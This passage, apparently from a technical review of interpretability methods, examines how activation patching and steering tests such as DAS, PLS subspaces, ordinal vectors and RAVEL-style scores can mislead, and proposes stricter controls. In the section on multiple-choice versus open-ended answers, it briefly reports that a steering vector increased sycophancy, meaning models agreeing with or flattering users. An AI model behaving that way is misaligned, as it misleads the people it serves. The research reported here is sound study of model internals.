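The test still doesn't work here, because the illusory diagonal also gives 5 after rescaling. The output depends on a single combination of the three numbers, so every direction points the same way once its disconnected part is removed. Replacing the first two numbers together does separate the two. It gives (5, 0, 1) and an output of 1, which shows that this pair normally carries nothing to the output. Makelov and colleagues made the equivalent check in GPT-2 when they patched the whole MLP activation.

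Wu and colleagues also objected to the evidence from real models. GPT-2 answers 91.6% of the name prompts correctly, so they considered a search that finds a direction changing 4.2% of answers to have found nothing. They pointed out that logit differences can exaggerate an effect. If a patch lowers the probability of "Mary" from 0.505 to 0.5025, it removes about half of the logit difference but has no practical effect. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a shift of this relative size matters for a single component, because three such components together would change the answer.

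The objection to the factual-recall experiment is more damaging. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues argued that such a direction may only make the model return the other prompt's answer, and would probably fail on other facts. The name experiment doesn't have this weakness, since its test prompts used new names, objects, places and sentence templates. The connection with ROME doesn't rest only on those trained directions either, because Makelov and colleagues also started from ROME's edits.

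The two groups disagree less about the measurements. When Wu and colleagues repeated the name experiment, their edits changed about 70% of answers when made in the residual stream and 4% when made in the MLP layer. They consider DAS reliable if researchers judge it by changed answers on new examples. The published steering results for the relation index do not meet this standard.

### Is a subspace from PLS less exposed?

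DAS trains a direction for its effect on the output, so it can find a combination of disconnected and dormant parts if that combination produces the effect. PLS finds only directions in which the activations vary with the labels, so it gives no weight to a coordinate that is always 0.

In the example with two coordinates, PLS would therefore choose (1, 0). Patching along it would have no effect, and the researcher would correctly conclude that the model doesn't use it. In the network with three hidden numbers, PLS would choose (1, 0, 1)/√2. Patching along this direction gives (5, 0, 5), the same state that an input of 5 produces. PLS tends to find directions in which activations naturally vary. When it chooses a wrong direction, that direction is more likely to be unused than to activate a dormant one when patched. A successful edit along a PLS direction is therefore better evidence that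 the model uses the direction than an equally successful edit along a DAS direction.

Three problems remain. First, Dai and colleagues searched for the edit strength, α. If they chose it for its effect on the answer, they reintroduced some of the selection that PLS avoids, though only in the choice of strength.

Second, a coordinate may be almost dormant. Suppose the second coordinate is 0.01 when the first is 1, and −0.01 when the first is −1. Common PLS software rescales all coordinates to the same spread before fitting, so it would give these two equal weight. Patching along the resulting diagonal, from (1, 0.01) into (−1, −0.01), gives (0.01, 1), which makes the second coordinate 100 times its normal size. Researchers can detect this by comparing each coordinate after the edit with its range in ordinary runs.

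Third, PLS collects everything that varies with the index. In the small network, the PLS direction includes the first hidden number, which does nothing. In a language model, the subspace could include the relation's meaning, its usual place in the story and other correlated information. An edit changes all of these together, so a successful edit shows that the model uses something in the subspace, which may not be the index.

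Controls that use random directions cannot distinguish between these possibilities. Kobrosly (2026), in *Relational Rank Geometry in Transformers*, used stricter controls on Llama models with 70 and 405 billion parameters. The 32 prompts showed grids in which YES and NO marked which entries were related. Each grid had a "corrupt" version with different marks and a different correct answer. Kobrosly moved the layer 5 activations of the marker words in the corrupt version towards those in the original, "clean" version.

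Kobrosly tested the two parts of the edit separately: the average of the marker activations and their arrangement around that average. Changing the arrangement restored the clean answer, while changing only the average had a negligible effect, as did random noise of the same size. Shuffling or mirroring the arrangement at the right tokens, or making the clean change at the wrong tokens, failed or did much worse. A clean arrangement from a different prompt worked.

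Those controls rule out the possibility that any large change at important tokens would produce the answer. A comparable control for the relation index would still edit "Australia" within the five-dimensional subspace, using a step of the same length but at right angles to the relation step. If the direction of the relation step matters, this edit should not favour "France".

### Activations the model would not produce

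Premise 4 connects edited runs with ordinary ones. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues tested it for three common methods and found that all three produced activations outside the natural distribution. One method, a forerunner of the relation-index step, was the average-difference edit that Feng and Steinhardt used to swap binding IDs. The edits had the intended effect on answers, but the edited activations differed from natural ones more than natural ones differ from each other. The researchers stress that this does not make the original conclusions wrong.

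They built a small network to show what can go wrong. It assigns an activation to class A if the total output of three units is above 0, and to class B otherwise. Each unit outputs 0 unless its input is positive. Each class has two natural activations, and the average difference between the classes is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
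| Natural A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| Natural B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| Natural B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| First B after the edit: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| Second B after the edit: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

Adding the difference moves both B activations into class A, but the first one changes class through unit 3, which is inactive for every natural activation. A researcher who looked only at the classes would miss this and conclude that the edit shows how the network normally recognises class A.

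Averaging is part of the problem, because an average of natural activations may not be a natural activation. The average of the two natural A activations is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0). All three units output 0 for this average, so the network assigns it to class B.

Such an edit can also have effects that appear only in other contexts. Grant and colleagues extended the network with a third class, C, and an extra context value. After the edit, the network's output was still A when this value was below 0.75, but it was C above 0.75, although C normally requires a value of at least 1. Tests using only values below 0.75 would have missed this change.

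An edit can leave the natural distribution without doing harm. In the network with three hidden numbers, patching the third gives (1, 0, 5), which no input produces because the first and third numbers are normally equal. The mismatch has no effect on the output, which doesn't depend on the first number. Grant and colleagues call a divergence harmless if later computation is the same with or without it. They add that whether a divergence is harmless depends on the claim, since it may leave the final answer unchanged but alter a layer in between.

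For the relation index, an edited position could be unusual but harmless if later layers respond only to the cell it falls in. A position near the edge of cell (2, 2) would then work as well as one in the middle. The perturbation test is more problematic. In the simplified picture, an α of 0.5 moves an attribute from (3, 4) to (4.5, 6), but the stories contain only three entities and four relations, so no natural attribute has a position like that. Some of the fall in accuracy may come from moving attributes outside the grid.

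Whether an edited activation stays natural also depends on the shape of the natural distribution. Grant and colleagues proved that exchanging single coordinates between activations will eventually produce a point outside the region they came from, unless that region is a box with sides parallel to the axes. For example, if the natural activations fill a circle of radius 1, combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle at 1.41 from the centre. If the cells form a regular grid, they fill a box, so changing the relation index alone should lead to another natural position.

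If the indices lie on a curve, however, a straight step can miss it. Take three indices at (1, 0), (0.71, 0.71) and (0, 1), on a circle of radius 1. The step from the first to the second is (−0.29, 0.71). Multiplying this step by an α of 1.6 leads to (0.53, 1.13), which is 1.25 from the centre. This point is on neither the circle nor the straight line between two indices. Kobrosly cites a growing literature finding that concepts can form curved surfaces in activation space, and that steering along the surface can change behaviour more faithfully than steering in a straight line. The grid that Dai and colleagues plotted is only rough and shows two of the dimensions they edited.

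A direct test of premise 4 would compare the edited activation with natural activations that have the intended indices. The researcher could shift "Australia" from relation index 1 to 2, then collect the activations for "Australia" from stories in which something was designed there. If the edit works as intended, the edited activation should be close to the natural ones. Grant and colleagues used a similar comparison as a training objective for DAS. In a synthetic task, this objective reduced the distance between the edited and natural distributions from 0.032 to 0.007 without reducing accuracy. They warn that a small distance lowers the risk of activating a hidden pathway but doesn't eliminate it.

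### Other accounts that fit the same edits

Even a natural-looking edit may be compatible with several explanations. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examines causal abstraction, which matches parts of a network to the variables of a simpler algorithm. Researchers test the match by changing a variable in the algorithm and the matching part of the network, then checking whether the outputs agree. The paper proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network can match any algorithm if there is no limit on how complicated the matching function can be.

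The main assumption is that different inputs produce different activations. A sufficiently flexible function can then map four activations, one for each pair of entity and relation, to the corners of a square, however they were originally arranged. A researcher can change one coordinate and convert the result back into an activation that gives the desired output. The edit works even though the function created the square arrangement.

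Sutter and colleagues showed that this happens in practice. With a flexible function, they got 100% agreement on the task with Mary and John in untrained language models with random weights. They also matched the algorithm to trained models too small to perform the task. As training progressed, simpler functions were enough for a perfect match.

The relation index avoids the extreme version of this objection because PLS is linear, and a linear projection onto five directions cannot rearrange scattered points into any desired grid. However, this protection depends on the assumption that models encode information linearly, and Sutter and colleagues note increasing evidence that some information is encoded in other ways. Their dilemma is that a linear method may miss part of the mechanism, while a more flexible one may create a match by itself, and no principle determines how much flexibility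 is right. Fitting the same PLS projection to a model with random weights would at least show how much of the decoding depends on training.

Linearity doesn't make an explanation unique either. Méloux and colleagues, cited by Sutter and colleagues, show that many algorithms can match the same network. An explanation is identifiable if the evidence rules out all alternatives, and there are at least three reasons to doubt that evidence from steering does so.

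Different steering vectors can have identical effects. If the output depends only on the second of two coordinates, adding (0, 1), (5, 1) or (−3, 1) changes it by the same amount. More generally, adding a component that later layers don't use to a steering vector won't change the answers, so the answers alone can't identify the vector. Fitting the directions to natural variation, as PLS does, narrows the set of possible vectors, but it uses information that the answers don't supply.

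A second reason is that a subspace has no preferred axes. The two coordinates (entity index, relation index) contain the same information as their sum and difference. For example, a sum of 4 and a difference of 0 give (2, 2). Finding the subspace therefore doesn't establish that the model has one variable for entities and another for relations. Establishing that requires evidence that later components use the two indices separately.

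The third reason is that a network may contain pathways that cancel out. Wu and colleagues give the example of computing x − x + x. The result is x, but either positive term could carry it while the other cancels with −x. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that their illusory MLP direction could be part of such a cancelling pair. They consider this unlikely, because their argument implies that almost every MLP layer between two communicating components would then contain such a pair. They also concede that rotating the hidden numbers of their small network makes the illusory direction look like the faithful one. They reject the equivalent rotation in a real model because it would mix separate components, such as an MLP layer and the residual stream.

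The relation index may be a coordinate for the relation's meaning or an address for each fact. Both accounts predict many of the same changed answers, so more edits on stories in the usual order would not help decide between them. Testing premise 5 requires texts for which the two accounts predict different answers.

### Sufficiency, necessity and mediation

"The model uses this subspace" can mean three things, and different edits test them:

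| Claim | Meaning | Edit that tests it | Evidence for the relation index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Changing the subspace is enough to change the answer | Patch or steer it while the prompt stays the same | Steering shifts the logits |
| Necessity | The model cannot answer correctly without the information there | Remove that information | Perturbation reduces accuracy |
| Mediation | In a normal run, the prompt affects the answer through the subspace | Change the prompt while holding the subspace at its old value | No direct test |

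The perturbation test is only indirect evidence of necessity because it doesn't remove the index. Multiplying every position by 1.5 leaves the cells distinct and in the same order, so an observer could still recover all the indices after rescaling. The result shows that the model is sensitive to these directions. A better test of necessity would give every attribute the same average position in the subspace. As with any ablation, unchanged accuracy would not rule out that the model normally uses the subspace.

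A test of mediation would use two versions of the question about the table and the brush. The answer is "China" with the exemplar "table to Australia" and "France" with "table to Italy". The researcher would run the second version but hold the last token's coordinates in the subspace at their values from the first. If the exemplar affects the answer only through the subspace, the model should still answer "China". If it answers "France", information about the relation has affected the answer through something other than the subspace.

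The exemplar's effect could also depend only partly on the subspace. Suppose changing the exemplar normally moves the difference between the two logits from 4 in favour of "China" to 4 in favour of "France", a total of 8. If holding the subspace fixed reduces this movement to 2, most of the effect depends on the subspace, but some does not. Steering alone cannot measure this share, because a large enough edit can change the answer even if the normal signal in the subspace is weak.

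All three tests depend on premise 4. In the network with hidden numbers (x, 0, x), the illusory diagonal passes every one of them:

| Test | Edit to the third number | Edit along the diagonal |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency: input 1, patch from input 5 | (1, 0, 5), output 5 | (3, 2, 1), output 5 |
| Necessity: input 5, set the position to 0 | (5, 0, 0), output 0 | (2.5, −2.5, 5), output 0 |
| Mediation: input changes from 1 to 5, hold the old position | (5, 0, 1), output 1 | (3, −2, 5), output 1 |

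The outputs are identical, but every edit along the diagonal gives the second number a value it never has in a normal run. Editing the third number also produces unnatural combinations, but only by changing its relation to the first number, which has no effect on the output. To tell the two kinds of edit apart, a researcher has to look at what each one changes inside the network and which of those changes the later computation depends on.

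## What a good steering test measures

How well a steering edit appears to work depends partly on what the researcher measures. Suppose a researcher tries two edits on ten questions. Before any edit, the original answer's logit is 6 higher than the intended answer's on every question.

| | Lead of the original answer after the edit | Average shift | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit A | 1 on all ten questions | 5.0 | 0 of 10 |
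| Edit B | −2 on three questions, still 6 on the other seven | 2.4 | 3 of 10 |

Edit A shifts the logits twice as much as Edit B, but it never changes an answer. Dai and colleagues reported logits for the relation index, so their edits could resemble either A or B. Even if an edit raises the intended answer's logit above the original answer's, the model may still output something else. For example, if the logits after an edit are 7 for the original answer, 8 for the intended answer and 9 for a third country, the model outputs the third country.

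### Counting whole answers

Checking only the first word of an answer can mislead. In one of Zhou's tests, Gemma read a list in which the first person eats apple crumble and the second eats pear tart, and was asked about the first person. Zhou replaced the last token's activation with one from another list, where the question was about the second person and the answer was "baked trout". When Zhou did this at one layer, Gemma answered "pear tart", the second fact in its own list. At a much later layer, it answered "baked apple crumble", which combines the first word of the other list's answer with the original answer.

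A researcher who scored only the first word would count "baked apple crumble" as a successful transfer of "baked trout". One layer after Gemma's main test layer, 67.0% of the outputs began with the first token of the other list's answer, but the complete answer appeared in at most 9.8% of cases at any layer.

A good steering test also includes invalid answers in the total. Suppose an edit gives the intended answer in 8 of 100 cases, another valid answer in 5 and garbled text in 87. Its success rate is 8%, but discarding the garbled text would raise it to 62%. Zhou counted invalid and unfinished answers as failures, and also kept the questions that the model had answered wrongly before the edit.

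### Controls, ceilings and new words

A random control shows how often a push of the same size produces the intended answer by chance, so the random vector has to be as long as the steering vector. Length can also explain much of an apparent difference in strength between two steering vectors. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reports that giving vectors from different source data the same length removed much of the difference in their strength.

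The control also measures how often the model gives the intended answer without being steered. In Zhou's lists with two people and two relations, Qwen sometimes confused what a person eats with what that person carries, so it gave the intended answer in 5.7% of relation tests with random vectors, and about as often with no edit. A steering vector that scored 6% on these tests would therefore have done only about as well as a random one.

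A ceiling helps to explain a low score. In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the ordinal vector succeeded in 72.2% of cases with a plain prompt but only 48.0% with the model's chat format. The ceiling, which is the success rate when using the model's own activation for the target question, fell by the same 24 points, from 90.3% to 66.1%. Most of the drop in the vector's success rate therefore probably has little to do with the vector's quality.

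Testing on new material guards against two kinds of error. The first is that a vector may work only for the words that produced it, so Zhou tested on 64 sets of names and foods that shared no complete name or food with the sets used to calculate the vectors.

The second error comes from tuning the edit's strength on the same questions used to measure its success. Suppose an edit succeeds half the time at every strength, and a researcher tries seven strengths on 100 questions. If the seven results vary independently, the best will average about 57%, although no strength is better than another. Choosing the strength on one set of questions and measuring success on another removes this bias.

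The same applies to choosing a layer. For Llama and most of the additional models, Zhou scored each layer on separate words:

score of a layer = gain from the ordinal vector − average gain from random vectors − rise in invalid answers

Zhou then took the earliest layer within two points of the best. For Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma, earlier experiments on separate words had already determined the layer.

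In three of Dai and colleagues' five domains, the word lists are too short to test the relation index on entirely new words. Each story in the country domain needs 12 countries, and the list has only 23, so any two stories share at least one. The lists of 20 cities and 16 jobs have the same problem. The researchers assigned these words to cells at random, so their steps probably don't depend mainly on particular words, but longer lists would make this easy to check.

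### Changing one attribute and leaving the others alone

An edit can produce the intended answer and also change things it should leave alone. *RAVEL* (Huang et al., 2024) tests whether a method can find the part of an activation that controls one attribute of an entity without affecting its other attributes.

*SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, includes this evaluation. In its example, the aim is to make a model place Paris in Japan while still answering that people in Paris speak French. The method selects part of the activation for "Tokyo" and copies it into the activation for "Paris". The test then calculates three scores:

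cause = share of questions about the target attribute that the model answers with Tokyo's value

isolation = share of questions about other attributes on which the edit leaves the answer unchanged

disentanglement = weighted average of cause and isolation

The final score for a type of entity, such as cities, is the average disentanglement over all its attributes. *SAEBench* gives cause and isolation equal weight. With only two attributes, country and language, the scores would be:

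| Edit to "Paris" | Country | Language | Cause | Isolation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | France | French | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Copy the whole activation | Japan | Japanese | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Copy only the part for the country | Japan | French | 1 | 1 | 1 |

An average of 0.5 doesn't show that a method works, because doing nothing and copying everything both reach it. The two separate scores are more informative than the average. A perfect score may be impossible. Huang and colleagues note that a model may not fully separate two attributes, in which case no method can change one without affecting the other.

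RAVEL tests facts learned in training, but the same idea applies to facts stated in a prompt. If a researcher moved "Berlin" into cell (2, 1), asking the model where Jose was born would measure cause. Isolation would require the model to still link "Berlin" to Jose rather than Sean, and to still place Berlin in Germany.

For an edit to the question, isolation means that the answer is still about the same entity. Suppose shifting the relation index produced the brush's place of design in 50 of 100 cases and another product's place of design in 30. The edit would have changed the relation correctly in 80 cases, but in 30 of those it would also have changed the entity.

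### Steering towards a letter

A steering vector built from multiple-choice questions may represent an option's letter instead of its meaning. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What Does Activation Steering Control?* with NormBank, a dataset that labels behaviour as taboo, normal or expected in a given situation. They built the vectors from prompts in which A meant "taboo", B meant "normal" and C meant "expected".

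When "expected" is labelled C, a vector that pushes the model from "taboo" towards "expected" may be pushing it towards the idea of expected behaviour or towards the letter C. To distinguish the two, Gao and colleagues kept the vector fixed and reassigned the letters. If A now means "expected" and C means "normal", a vector for the idea should push the model towards A, while a vector for the letter should still push it towards C.

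They calculated two effects from the same edited runs:

letter effect = change in the score of the target's old letter − change in the score of the starting label's old letter

meaning effect = change in the score of the target's new letter − change in the score of the starting label's new letter

The scores are log probabilities, and the table shows averages over four models after subtracting the effects of random vectors of equal length.

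| A, B, C mean | Letter effect | Meaning effect |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo, normal, expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| Expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| Normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |
| Normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| Taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| Expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |

With the original letters, the two effects are identical, so tests with those letters cannot distinguish them. After every reassignment, the letter effect is larger.

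The letter effect depends on where in the prompt the vector comes from. When Gao and colleagues took the activations at the end of the described situation, before the model had read the answer options, the effect, measured in probability, fell from 0.218 to 0.004. They also isolated the part of each vector that lies along the directions with the most influence on the logits of the option letters. This part contained 15.4% of the vector's squared length but retained 96.3% of the letter effect. The rest of the vector retained 1.0%.

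In a larger test that also varied the order of the options and replaced the letters with other symbols, however, Qwen's answers followed the meaning more than the letter. On Social Chemistry 101, a dataset of actions labelled bad, OK or good, meaning had a larger effect than the letter under all five reassignments. Gao and colleagues therefore recommend testing whether each vector follows the letter or the meaning.

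Multiple-choice scores can also differ from a model's behavior in open-ended answers. In two Llama-2 models, a published refusal vector greatly raised the multiple-choice score but didn't clearly increase refusals in open-ended answers. The sycophancy vector, for the tendency to agree with or flatter the user, lowered the multiple-choice score but increased sycophancy in open-ended answers.

In the relation-index and ordinal-vector experiments, the model answers in words, so the vectors can't work simply by making an option's letter more likely. They could still make particular output words more likely at the last token, where the model computes its answer. A researcher could check this by having the model give the answer in another form. If a relation-index edit changes "China" to "France", the same edit should change "Beijing" to "Paris" when the question is about the country's capital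 instead of its name.

### Steering across formats

A vector can strongly influence a task in one format and fail in another. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) examined this in *Causality ≠ Invariance* using function vectors, which researchers build from the attention heads that most affect a task. They presented each of seven relations, such as a word and its antonym, in three formats: open-ended prompts in English, open-ended prompts in another language and multiple-choice questions.

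Function vectors for the same relation were nearly at right angles when one came from open-ended prompts and the other from multiple-choice prompts. In Llama-3.1-70B, vectors from one type of question had an average cosine of 0.90, even across different relations. The vectors therefore contained a lot of information about format.

Opiełka and colleagues also built "concept vectors" from heads selected by a different method. They compared each head's outputs for every pair of prompts, and scored the head highly if its outputs were similar for prompts with the same relation, whatever their format. In each of the four models tested, the two methods' top 20 heads had at most four in common.

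The comparison used prompts that mix antonym examples with French translation examples and end with a word such as "salty". Without steering, Llama-3.1-70B gave a probability of 49% to the start of the French translation and 2% to the antonym, "sweet". For each antonym vector, the table shows which token gained the most probability and by how many percentage points.

| Source of the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
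|---|---|---|
| Open-ended, English | "sweet", +56 | "sweet", +49 |
| Open-ended, French | Start of a French antonym, +31 | "sweet", +54 |
| Multiple choice | Opening bracket, +53 | "sweet", +35 |

The function vector from multiple-choice prompts pushed the model to write a bracket, as if it were about to choose an option. Its effect was large, but on the format rather than the relation. Concept vectors were more consistent across formats, but they usually had a smaller effect than a function vector had in its own format. A researcher who compared the vectors only on open-ended English prompts would prefer the function vector and miss its dependence on format.

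The ordinal vector does fairly well on this kind of test. Zhou calculated one set of vectors from lists and another from paragraphs, using the same names and foods, and applied both to new paragraphs. The vectors from lists worked slightly better in Qwen (44.0% against 40.2%) and Llama (10.2% against 8.5%), and clearly better in Gemma (43.4% against 32.3%). So steering must work less often on paragraphs than on lists for some reason other than the vector being specific to lists.

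Dai and colleagues found similar logit shifts in tables, template sentences and stories, but they do not say whether they recalculated the steps for each format. If they did, the results show that the method works in all three formats, but not that the formats share a direction. Showing that would require a step calculated in one format to work in another.

### Competing targets and unreliable effects

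A vector that works in every format may still affect more than the concept it is named after. Xu and Sun (2026), in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, built one vector for Kantian deontology, which judges an act by the rule it follows, and another for act utilitarianism, which judges it by the welfare it produces. Prompting a model to use one framework raised that framework's score and lowered the other's, but the vectors moved both scores similarly.

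Xu and Sun found that the deontology and utilitarianism vectors share most of their direction, and they interpret the shared part as a request to apply some ethical framework. Suppose the vectors are (3, 1) for deontology and (3, −1) for utilitarianism, the deontology score is the sum of the two coordinates, and the utilitarian score is the first minus the second. Adding the deontology vector raises the deontology score by 4, which looks like a success, but it also raises the utilitarian score by 2. Comparisons with random vectors or an unedited model wouldn't reveal the second increase unless the researcher also measured the utilitarian score.

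For a shift from "manufactured in" to "designed in", the competing targets are the country the brush was exported to and the country where it was banned. If their scores rise as much as the score of the country where it was designed, the step may only be making the model use a different relation, rather than "designed in" specifically.

A steering vector's effect can also depend on which answer was already more probable. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* describes a vector for Gemma-3-4B that was meant to favour correct answers but instead favoured whichever answer, correct or wrong, had the higher probability beforehand.

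Relation-index steering weakens the leading answer, so it doesn't have this problem, but it might favour whichever answer comes second. Researchers could test this by comparing results on questions where the expected answer starts in second place with results on questions where it starts much lower.

An average can also hide failures. If a vector shifts the logit difference by 3 in the intended direction on 60% of questions and by 2 in the wrong direction on the rest, the average shift is still 1 in the intended direction. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) cites 2024 work by Tan and colleagues showing that the same vector can work on some inputs and fail, weaken or reverse on others.

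*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) compared 50 behaviours and found no meaningful relationship between how far apart the activations were for positive and negative examples of a behaviour and how strongly the model showed that behaviour after steering. This distance therefore did not predict which vectors would work. The spacing between Zhou's fact addresses did predict success, and although the tasks are too different for a direct comparison, Xu and Sun's results also suggest that separation from competing targets matters.

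### The two experiments compared

The steering experiments on the relation index and the ordinal vector meet these standards to different degrees:

| Standard | Relation index (Dai and colleagues) | Ordinal vector (Zhou) |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Logits of the original and expected answers | Complete answers, with invalid ones counted as failures |
| Random control | None reported for steering, only for the perturbation test | Random vectors of equal length |
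| Ceiling | None reported | The model's own activation for the target question |
| Strength | Search between 0.4 and 1.6, with no stated criterion | Vector added at its original length in the main test |
| Held-out material | Not stated for steering | 64 new sets of names and foods |
| Side effects | Other answers not reported | Wrong and invalid answers counted, but no separate isolation score |

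Dai and colleagues could easily close several of the gaps for the relation index. They could have the model write its answer after each edit and count how often it names each of the story's twelve attributes. They could also fix the edit's strength in advance and add a random control and a ceiling.

The most valuable missing test would combine these measurements with a story in which each explanation predicts a different answer. The researcher would calculate the step from relation index 1 to 2 in the usual stories, where the order is "manufactured in", "designed in", "exported to" and "banned in". The same step would then go into a story with a new order:

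- The table was designed in Italy, made in Australia, exported to Germany and banned in Mexico.
- The brush was designed in France, banned in Spain, made in China and exported to Egypt.

The question would be "given like table to Italy, brush to", and the unedited answer should be "France". After the researcher adds the step at the last token, the possible answers have different meanings:

| Answer | What it would suggest |
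|---|---|
| China | The step moves to the second type of relation that the text introduces |
| Spain | The step moves to the next fact about the brush |
| Egypt | The step moves along an order of meanings from the usual stories, from "designed in" to "exported to" |
| France | The step has too little effect, or works only in the usual order |

The prediction for meaning is the least certain, because the relations' meanings may not lie along a single line. In that case, the step might leave the answer at "France" or produce an unrelated answer. The researcher would use the model's own last-token activation for the question "given like table to Australia, brush to", whose correct answer is "China", as the ceiling. If the step produced "China" almost as often as this activation did, and random vectors of equal length rarely did, that would be strong evidence for a relation index.
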